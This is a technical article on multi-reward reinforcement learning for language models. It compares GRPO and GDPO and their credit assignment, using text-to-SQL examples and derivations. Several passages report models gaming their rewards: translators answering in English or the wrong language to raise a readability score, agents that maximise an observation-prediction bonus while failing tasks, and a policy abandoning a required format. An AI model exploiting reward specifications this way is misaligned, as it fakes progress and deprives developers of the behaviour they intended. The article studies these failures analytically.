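# Sparse and entangled rewards: assigning credit when a language model is trained on several rewards at once

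## How a language model learns from several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, and they often score each response on several criteria at once, such as whether it is correct, follows a required format and stays within a length limit. The training procedure usually adds these scores and applies the total to the whole response. This leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is determining how much each action contributed to the result. If a response loses a point for one misplaced word, the correction also applies to every other word.

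### From a prompt to a list of scores

A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's rule for assigning probabilities as the policy. A complete response sampled from the policy is a rollout. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield different rollouts, and many training methods sample a group of them to compare.

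Once a rollout is complete, a verifier scores it. The verifier may be a short program, another model, or anything else that returns a number, because the training procedure uses only the score. Xiao and Zhu define the reward as zero at every step except the last, as is usual for language models. This reward for the finished rollout is called an outcome reward, while a process reward scores an intermediate step.

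Text-to-SQL is a convenient example. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A text-to-SQL model receives a question in ordinary English and a description of the database's tables, and must write a query that answers the question. Software can check much of the response by looking for the required layout, running the query, and comparing the output with that of a reference query.

Researchers turn these checks into rewards in different ways. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) uses a weighted sum of five components, including one for format, one for whether the query runs and its result matches the reference, and one for the share of the reference query's tables and columns that the model's query also uses. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 1.0 for the right result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that fails. It adds 0.1 for following the prescribed format and gives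 a separate reward for exploring the database's structure well. According to *Progress-SQL* (2026), format rewards typically require the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its query inside another. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 is rewarded only for the right result, and *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports that the model's developers avoided more elaborate rewards because of unstable training.

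A simplified version has three verifiers, each returning 0 or 1. The question is which customers placed more than ten orders last year, and the policy produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | Format | Query executes | Right result | Sum | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | One wrong comparison operator |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Required tags missing |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Query fails to run |

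A rollout's three scores form its reward vector, which is (1, 1, 0) for B. B's query selects customers with at least ten orders, so it also returns those with exactly ten. C's query is correct but lacks the tags that should enclose it.

C's scores assume that the verifiers can still find the query in the untagged text and run it. A stricter checker would find no query between the tags and score C (0, 0, 0), making a formatting error look like a failure on all three criteria. Conversely, a broken query can lose the model its format reward in *TRUST-SQL*, because that reward requires, among other things, that no execution errors occur during the run. Even in the simplified example, the verifiers are not independent, since a query that does not run cannot return the right result.

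The rewards for B and C both sum to 2, but B needs only one operator changed, and C needs only the tags added. A training procedure that receives only the sum can't tell the two cases apart.

### From a score to a change in the policy

The methods in common use are policy-gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one line, which with the advantage as the score reads:

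$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy assigned to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely after that text. The advantage $A_t$ is a number that measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more probable after similar text, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero contributes no change. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

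Suppose that at one point in a query the policy gives the operator `>=` a probability of 0.40 and the operator `>` a probability of 0.60, and that a rollout contains `>=`. Suppose also that training directly adjusts the two raw scores from which the model computes these probabilities, with a step size of 0.5. The probability of `>=` falls to 0.27 if the advantage is −1 and rises to 0.55 if it is +1. Whether `>=` is correct affects the update only through the advantage, so a wrong operator in a response that scores well becomes more likely.

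The formula follows from the aim of the training, which is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$ over rollouts $\tau$. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Differentiating the expected reward therefore gives one term for each token:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

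The reward of the whole rollout, $R(\tau)$, multiplies every term, so even the simplest form of the method treats all tokens equally. This is correct on average. A token that makes no difference to the reward appears in both good and bad rollouts, and the updates to its probability cancel out over enough of them, but they generally do not cancel out over the few rollouts in a single training step.

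Two standard refinements reduce the noise. The first leaves out of each token's update any reward that arrived before that token, since the token cannot have influenced it. Xiao and Zhu derive this step. It helps when rewards arrive throughout a sequence, but it changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because every token comes before that reward.

The other is the baseline. If rewards are 0 or 1, the raw formula pushes up every token of a successful rollout and ignores a failed one entirely. Subtracting the expected reward $b$ gives failures a negative score and leaves successes with a positive one. The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is the advantage in its plainest form. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, provided that $b$ does not depend on which token the policy samples, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one:

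$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What changes is the scatter of individual updates around that average.

Something has to supply the expected reward. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic, a second model that predicts future reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with a simpler device, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The paper gives two reasons: a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate on all the others. GRPO samples $G$ rollouts for one prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

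$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful rollout then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. (Programs that divide by $G-1$ in computing the standard deviation get 1.62 and −0.54.)

GRPO gives every token of rollout $i$ the same advantage, because the right side of its formula doesn't depend on the token index $t$. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, which used groups of 64 rollouts, up to 1,024 tokens shared one advantage. Training still raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Lambert notes that other methods without a critic also apply a single value to the whole response.

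Tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts. The gradient differs from token to token, and a token that the policy already considered almost certain has little room to rise. GRPO also stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction during an update. These differences depend on the policy's own probabilities and don't show which token was responsible for the reward.

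With several rewards there is one more step, and it comes before all of this. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the common practice as adding up the rewards and giving the total to GRPO:

$$r_i = w_1 r_{i,1} + w_2 r_{i,2} + \dots + w_n r_{i,n}$$

The weights $w$ reflect how much the developer cares about each criterion, and are often all set to one. Turning a reward vector into a single number this way is called scalarisation. It entangles the rewards, so the update to an opening tag depends partly on whether a comparison operator far down in the query was right.

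### Two forms of credit assignment

The problem is older than language models. Marvin Minsky named it in 1961 in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses a game, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among them. One option is to split it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions are largely independent, and that machines built that way solve only weak problems. GRPO comes close to this equal split because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

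Minsky's example was Richard Friedberg's attempt to make a machine learn to write programs for a very simple simulated computer. The machine produced random programs of 64 instructions, and whenever one succeeded, it reinforced each instruction at its position in the program. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because it reinforced instructions one by one, whereas credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. The same problem arises in crediting each part of an SQL query separately, since `>` is right or wrong only in combination with the column and number on either side of it.

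Later work divides the problem in two. Temporal credit assignment means working out which moment mattered. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, give the example of a player who has won at checkers but can't easily tell which moves helped and which hurt. Structural credit assignment means working out which component mattered, and their example is judging what each robot on a soccer team contributed to a win. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, also counts the internal decisions behind a single action as components.

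Agogino and Tumer argue that the two forms are fundamentally equivalent, since each decision in a sequence can be treated as if a separate member of a team had made it. They also observe that when every member receives the team's score, nobody has an incentive to work against the team, but each member's own effect gets harder to detect as the team grows. Similarly, when all the tokens in a response share one advantage, each token's own effect gets harder to detect as the response gets longer.

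Training on several rewards involves both temporal and structural credit assignment. The temporal problem is to find the moment in the response that decided the scores, which arrive only after the last token. The structural problem is to find the part of the response responsible for a gain or a loss. Different verifiers check different parts: the format check tests the tags, the database tests the syntax, and the comparison of results tests the choice of columns and operators. Scalarisation makes the structural problem harder because it removes the record of which verifier was satisfied. Rollout B, for example, lost the point for its result because of the operator. The summed reward identifies neither the missing result point nor the operator, while the reward vector identifies only the missing result point.

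A query for one question is short, and a person could find the operator quickly. Most rollouts of current interest are far longer. Zhang (2026) surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models published up to July 2026. The survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical reasoning rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhang calls the single shared advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter rollouts.

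Runs are longer still for agents, which act over many turns and use tools between them. An agent's run lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely totals between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, runs averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a turn. Credit assignment then has two levels, the turn and the tokens within it, and the tools may respond differently if the run is repeated. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake.

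## What is lost when rewards are added before rollouts are compared

GRPO discards two kinds of information from the verifiers before it assigns one advantage to every token of a response. Adding the rewards together removes information about which ones a rollout earned, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes the size of the differences between rollouts. A change to the formula can fix one of these losses without fixing the other.

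### What the sum discards

The first loss can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. Suppose a rollout earns each of three independent rewards with probability one half. The eight possible reward vectors are equally likely, so a vector carries 3 bits. The sum takes only four values, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and carries on average

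$$2\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 \;+\; 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{3} \;\approx\; 1.81 \text{ bits.}$$

If each rollout receives ten independent binary rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the vector of rewards carries 10 bits of information and their sum carries about 2.7. Each further reward of this kind adds one bit to the vector but very little to the sum.

Real rewards overlap and aren't each earned exactly half the time, so the vector in the text-to-SQL example carries fewer than 3 bits. If the three rewards have weights of 1, 2 and 4, every vector has its own sum between 0 and 7, and anyone who knows the weights can work out which rewards the rollout earned. But the training procedure uses the sum only to decide in which direction and by how much to change the token probabilities, so it treats a rollout with a sum of 5 only as slightly better than one with a sum of 4. The bit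 counts are therefore an upper limit on the information that could reach the policy, and giving each vector a different sum doesn't in itself identify where a fault lies.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, give a short proof that many reward vectors lead to the same advantage. They train models to caption images, scoring each caption on precision, on coverage of a reference caption and on quality of language. Take one rollout with rewards $r_{1,1}, \dots, r_{1,K}$ and weighted sum $s_1 = \sum_k w_k r_{1,k}$, and hold the other rollouts in the group fixed. Their sums $s_2, \dots, s_G$ are then constants, so the group's mean and standard deviation depend on the first rollout only through $s_1$. Its advantage is therefore a function of $s_1$ alone:

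$$\hat{A}_1 = \frac{s_1 - \mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)} = f(s_1)$$

Two reward vectors with the same weighted sum must get the same advantage. If captions get continuous scores for precision, coverage and style, the vectors that share a sum lie on a plane, and every trade-off between the three scores on that plane gets the same advantage.

### What the division discards

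Liu and colleagues illustrate the second loss with two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, so that each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. When the totals are (0, 1), GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages for (0, 2) and for (1, 2). With two totals $a < b$, the better rollout lies half the gap above the mean, and the standard deviation is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap cancels:

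$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{(b-a)/\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Two rollouts with equal totals both get an advantage of zero, and any two with unequal totals get the same pair of advantages, so six different pairs of totals lead to only two results. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. They argue that a rollout should move the policy more when it earns both rewards and the other earns neither than when it is ahead by only one reward.

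The simplest fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) and DeepSeek-V3.2. A lead of one point then gives advantages of ±0.5, and a lead of two points gives ±1. The advantages now reflect the size of the difference, but still not which rewards produced it. In the text-to-SQL group, whose sums are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the advantages become 1, 0, 0 and −1, so rollouts B and C are still tied.

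Losing the size of a difference between rewards can ruin a training run. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this in agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The agents received a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small bonus, with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonus was often the main reward that still varied within the group. The coefficient then scales both the numerator and the denominator of GRPO's formula and cancels, so the small bonus produces a full-sized signal. Cutting $\lambda$ to 0.03 and then to 0.01 made no difference. The inflated advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 in size, and all the runs ended with agents that predicted their observations almost perfectly and completed at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard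 deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

### Standardising each reward before adding

Researchers were looking for alternatives to summing rewards well before GRPO. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a summariser by alternating between rewards from one small batch of examples to the next, so they did not have to choose scales and weights for a sum.

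Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, kept a single update and reversed the order of the two operations. They standardise each reward separately within the rollout group and add the results afterwards. Liu and colleagues published the same core step a few months later as Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, with weights and a further normalisation. For rollout $i$ and reward $k$, GDPO computes

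$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}.$$

In the first step, the mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts for one prompt, so a reward that is the same for all of them contributes zero. In the last step, they come from the whole training batch, which contains many prompts. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that runs without it sometimes failed to converge. Because it divides the advantages for every prompt by the same number, a rollout that beats the others by more still gets a larger advantage. With two rollouts, totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of ±0.71 before the batch step, but (0, 2) now gives ±1.41.

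For the four text-to-SQL rollouts, with equal weights and before the batch step, the calculation goes as follows.

| Rollout | Format | Query executes | Right result | GDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no fault | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| B: wrong operator | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.13 | 0 |
| C: tags missing | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0 |
| D: query fails | 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.87 | −1.87 | −1.22 |

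B and C now differ, but neither result shows where the fault is. GDPO applies a response's advantage uniformly to all its tokens, a step that *MemCalib* (2026) writes out. B's advantage therefore slightly raises the probability of all its tokens, including the wrong operator, while C's slightly lowers the probability of all its tokens, including an entirely correct query.

The well-formatted wrong answer (B) ranks above the correct answer without tags (C) because of what the other rollouts earned. Three of the four rollouts earned the format reward and only two earned the result reward. When nearly all rollouts earn a reward, its standard deviation is smaller, so missing it lowers a rollout's advantage more. If D had instead been a second correct query without tags, B would get −0.63 and C −0.37, reversing their order although neither response had changed. GRPO would keep them tied at −0.50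 each.

GDPO can also lose distinctions between rollouts when all the totals are equal, although Liu and colleagues claim that it keeps them. In their example, the first reward gives three rollouts scores of (1, 1, 0) and the second gives them (0, 0, 1). Each total is 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but that is true only of each reward taken alone. The first gives advantages of (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second gives (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which GDPO then adds with equal weights to get (0, 0, 0).

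The same cancellation occurs whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout, because one then falls by exactly as much as the other rises, and both have the same standard deviation. With three or more rewards, the advantages may not fully cancel when added, but only because different numbers of rollouts earned the different rewards. In the example with two rewards, the distinction would affect the policy's update only if each reward's advantage were applied to different tokens.

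### Whether equal sums deserve equal advantages

There is a more basic objection to GDPO. If the weighted sum really is what the developer wants, then B and C are equally good, and an advantage of zero for both is correct. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, state the objection formally. Multiplying out GDPO's sum for one prompt gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}\, r_{i,k} \;-\; \text{constant}.$$

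So GDPO still adds up the raw rewards, but it divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation for the prompt. GRPO divides the whole sum by one number, which doesn't change the ratios between the weights. If the developer chose the weights to express how much each raw reward is worth, GRPO preserves those relative values, while GDPO changes them from prompt to prompt.

In the text-to-SQL group, the weights change from 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 2 and 1.73, which accounts for the whole difference between B and C. Changing the weights is also enough to split up tied sums. This weakens an argument by Liu and colleagues, who show that GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values than GRPO as the number of rollouts or rewards grows. The higher count doesn't show that the new values are better guides to what the policy should do.

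How much the weights change depends on the rewards. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation can only be 0.50 or 0.58 if the reward varies, so the reweighting is slight. In a group of 16, the standard deviation ranges from 0.25, when one rollout differs from the rest, to 0.52, when the group splits evenly. A reward that is the same for nearly all rollouts can therefore count about twice as much as one that splits the group evenly. Continuous rewards can produce much larger changes.

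Separate standardisation doesn't deal with overlap either. If two verifiers largely measure the same thing, GDPO adds both advantages and counts the shared part twice. Olaleye and colleagues use whitening, which removes the correlation between the rewards before adding them. In tool-calling experiments with three and four rewards, their method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its accuracy on held-out questions was slightly lower. Their method also standardises across the batch instead of within each prompt, so whitening may not explain these differences. When two rewards are near-duplicates with unequal weights, whitening can also turn the lower weight negative. In a maths experiment, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the policy learned to avoid the required format.

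The best reply to the objection is that the raw sum is often not what anyone wanted, because the rewards come in arbitrary units. Ichihara and colleagues show that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training. Standardising each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71, and multiplying either raw reward by a positive constant then doesn't change the result.

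The translation experiments in *MO-GRPO* show that when one reward varies more than another, GRPO can improve the first at the expense of the second. Models were trained to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, in part because it answered in simple English, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. When each reward was standardised separately, as in *MO-GRPO*, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A judge model not used in training preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and preferred the *MO-GRPO* model's to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for *MO-GRPO*.

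Two more tests in the same paper suggest that this success came more from sensible rewards than from standardising within each group. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs dropped to 1.2%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model in 71.5% of comparisons, close to the 74.0% for *MO-GRPO*. They also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This also prevented the exploit, and standardising each reward separately within groups did only slightly better.

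*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses the same remedy for medical models, freezing each reward's mean and standard deviation before adding the rewards. The fixed values put the rewards on a common scale without changing their relative weights from one prompt to the next. Ichihara and colleagues say that this requires an extra pass over the data and that training can become unstable when the statistics differ between domains.

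Another defence of standardisation is that it stabilises training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size to each prompt. This argument applies to GRPO as much as to GDPO, and the division can also do harm, as it did with Wang's agents. GDPO is partly protected from that failure because it applies its weights after standardising. A prediction bonus with a weight of 0.1 would stay a tenth of the size of a full-weight reward, even in a group where nothing else varied.

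A last argument for GDPO is that it computes a separate advantage for each reward before adding the advantages together, so another method could assign each one to the tokens responsible for that reward. GRPO adds the rewards first, so it has only one combined advantage to assign.

### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with four rollouts per question and 100 training steps. The reward for correct format was 0 or 1, and the reward for choosing the right tools and arguments ranged from −3 to 3. They averaged the results on a standard tool-calling benchmark over five runs.

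| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The variant without the division never learned the format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the division makes training unstable. Another possible explanation is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so without the division, groups that differ only in format produce much smaller updates than groups that differ in correctness. GRPO's division enlarges those smaller updates, and GDPO also puts the two rewards on the same scale within each group. If this explanation is correct, we can infer little from the result about tasks whose rewards already have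 similar scales.

The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and tested them on five benchmarks. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four.

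GDPO's largest gains in accuracy over GRPO were on AIME. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GDPO's lead was 3.2 percentage points for this model, 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The smallest model is also the one whose correctness reward began to decline under GRPO after about 400 steps, so much of GDPO's lead on it may come from avoiding that decline.

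For the third task, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code. One reward was the share of tests passed, one was for running without errors, and one was for staying within the length limit, which counted only if the code passed every test. On four benchmarks the pass rates were nearly the same under both methods, with differences of at most 0.7 points. GDPO did better on the other two criteria. On the benchmark CodeContests, for example, the share of overlong responses was 15.8% against 19.3%, and the share of programs with errors was 2.5% against 3.9%. With only the test and length rewards the pattern was different. GDPO then raised pass rates by 1.1 to 3.3 points and left the length violations about where they were. (Liu and colleagues also tested different reward weights and other rewards that count only when the answer is correct.)

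*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of these comparisons while testing DARA, its own extension of GDPO. On tool calling, GDPO again beat GRPO, by a larger margin than before in format and a somewhat smaller one in accuracy. On a newer version of the benchmark, the rate of correct formatting rose from 81.0% under GRPO to 97.1% under GDPO for the smaller Qwen2.5 model, and from 88.8% to 96.6% for the larger. Accuracy rose by one to two points.

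Their maths results suggest the opposite. They used the same kind of training as Liu and colleagues but tested the models after 50 steps. They also measured the share of responses that were both correct and within the limit.

| Model | Method | Correct | Over the limit | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GRPO | 45.52% | 11.03% | 44.69% |
| | GDPO | 44.12% | 8.66% | 43.47% |
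| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.14% | 8.07% | 60.48% |
| | GDPO | 60.82% | 7.64% | 59.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GRPO | 58.26% | 9.73% | 56.74% |
| | GDPO | 57.45% | 6.82% | 56.48% |

GRPO scores higher on the combined measure for all three models, though only by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and GDPO exceeds the length limit less often. This is roughly what we would expect from Olaleye and colleagues' objection. Both rewards are 0 or 1, so there is no mismatch of units to correct. Once most responses are short enough, the length reward separates only a few rollouts from the rest of their group, and GDPO gives that reward more weight in those groups. The policy then trades some accuracy for shorter answers.

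But after 100 steps on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO did better than GDPO. It scored 62.76% on the combined measure, against 61.42% for GDPO, and broke the limit in 0.70% of responses, against 1.47%. These results don't strictly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who tested their models after 500 steps, but they show that GDPO isn't always better on every criterion.

Other results are just as mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO worked better than GRPO for an image generator trained on two very different rewards, a learned human-preference score and a binary checklist for faithfulness to the prompt. Ye and colleagues also found that separate standardisation worked better for captions.

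*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes four attempts with GDPO-style methods. None beat a single combined reward in which the lesser rewards depended on correctness. The account attributes the plain version's failure to five standardised rewards diluting the signal for correct answers. The evidence is thin because one of the other attempts crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the explanation fits the arithmetic, since correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight when five rewards on a common scale are weighted equally.

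The comparison of GDPO and GRPO in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on whether ties matter. Hu and colleagues trained four coding models on seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved over four benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest, at 48.88% against 47.28%. Hu and colleagues' own method did better than both on all four models, reaching 51.49% on the largest.

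Their method subtracts the group's mean from each rollout's total reward, as GRPO does, and changes only the divisor, which becomes the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards. Every rollout in a group has the same divisor, so two rollouts with equal totals still get equal advantages. With two rollouts and two rewards, the method also gives advantages of ±0.5 whether one rollout leads by one point or by two, so it repairs neither of the losses that Liu and colleagues describe. It does change how strongly each group counts in the update, which may explain its gains. At least on these coding tasks, a method could outperform GDPO without distinguishing B from C.

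## Why one score for a whole response teaches each token slowly

GRPO and GDPO both apply a single advantage to every token in a response, even when each token affects only a few of the rewards. A small model is enough to calculate how much this slows learning.

### A response with K decisions

Suppose a response consists of $K$ yes/no decisions, such as whether to write a tag or which of two operators to use. The policy makes each decision independently and gets it right half the time. Verifier $k$ checks only decision $k$ and returns $d_k$, which is 1 if the decision is right and 0 otherwise. The training procedure adds up the $K$ rewards and subtracts the expected total, $K/2$.

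Write $x_k = d_k - \tfrac12$, which is $+\tfrac12$ for a right decision and $-\tfrac12$ for a wrong one. The advantage of the whole response is then the sum of all the $x_j$. If one raw score controls the probability of getting decision $k$ right, the gradient for that score is also $x_k$. The update is the product of the two:

$$u_k \;=\; x_k \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j \;=\; x_k^2 + x_k\sum_{j\neq k} x_j \;=\; \tfrac14 + x_k\sum_{j\neq k} x_j$$

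A positive $u_k$ makes the right choice more likely. The $\tfrac14$ comes from the decision's own reward and is the same every time. The remaining term comes from the other $K-1$ rewards. Its average is zero, because the other decisions are equally likely to be right or wrong whatever happens at decision $k$. Each product $x_k x_j$ has a variance of $\tfrac1{16}$, and the products are uncorrelated, so the total variance is $(K-1)/16$. The signal-to-noise ratio for one rollout is therefore

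$$\frac{1/4}{\sqrt{K-1}\,/\,4} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}.$$

If decision $k$ received only its own reward, the update would be exactly $\tfrac14$ in every rollout, with no noise at all.

With three decisions, we can list every case in which the first one is right.

| The other two decisions | Advantage of the response | Update to the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Only the second right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
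| Only the third right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The four updates average 0.25, which matches the formula. But in the last case, training makes a right decision less likely because the whole response scored badly. By symmetry, training reinforces a wrong decision just as often.

In general, a right decision loses probability whenever fewer than half of all the decisions in the response are right. For odd $K$, the share of right decisions that suffer this is

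$$\frac12\left[1 - \binom{K-1}{(K-1)/2}\,2^{-(K-1)}\right].$$

Averaging over $N$ rollouts multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt N$, so reaching a ratio of 2 takes $4(K-1)$ rollouts.

| Decisions | Signal-to-noise ratio, one rollout | Right decisions penalised | Rollouts for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 25% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 31% | 16 |
| 13 | 0.29 | 39% | 48 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 46% | 400 |

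GDPO has the same problem. It standardises each reward before adding them, but all the rewards in this model have the same spread, so the combined advantage is almost unchanged. A reward that the policy earns with probability $p$ adds noise with variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. A reward that it earns 95% of the time adds about a fifth as much variance as one that it earns half the time.

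### Noise and bias

If the developer wants to maximise the sum of the rewards, entanglement adds noise to the update but no bias. The average update to decision $k$ is $\tfrac14$ whether the procedure uses all $K$ rewards or only the relevant one. (Factored policy gradients rely on this equality when they omit from each decision's update the rewards that decision cannot affect.) More rollouts therefore average out the noise. The same 48 rollouts serve all 13 decisions, and the averaging can extend over successive training steps if each step is small. This helps explain why training with one shared advantage works at all.

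Much of the noise comes from the update rule rather than the scores. If the verifiers are exact and the total is a plain sum, each rollout gives an equation in which the contributions of its right decisions add up to its total. Thirteen sufficiently different rollouts are then enough to solve for all thirteen contributions exactly. The policy gradient instead multiplies each decision's gradient by the total, so whatever the other twelve decisions added becomes noise in that decision's update.

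### Rewards that always move together

When two decisions are right or wrong together in every sampled rollout, neither averaging nor solving equations can separate their effects. Suppose getting the first decision right adds $a$ to the total score, getting the second right adds $b$, and rollouts with both right score 2 points more than rollouts with both wrong. Then $a + b = 2$, which holds if each decision adds one point, if the first adds two and the second adds none, or if the first adds three and the second subtracts one. More rollouts of these two kinds only repeat the same equation.

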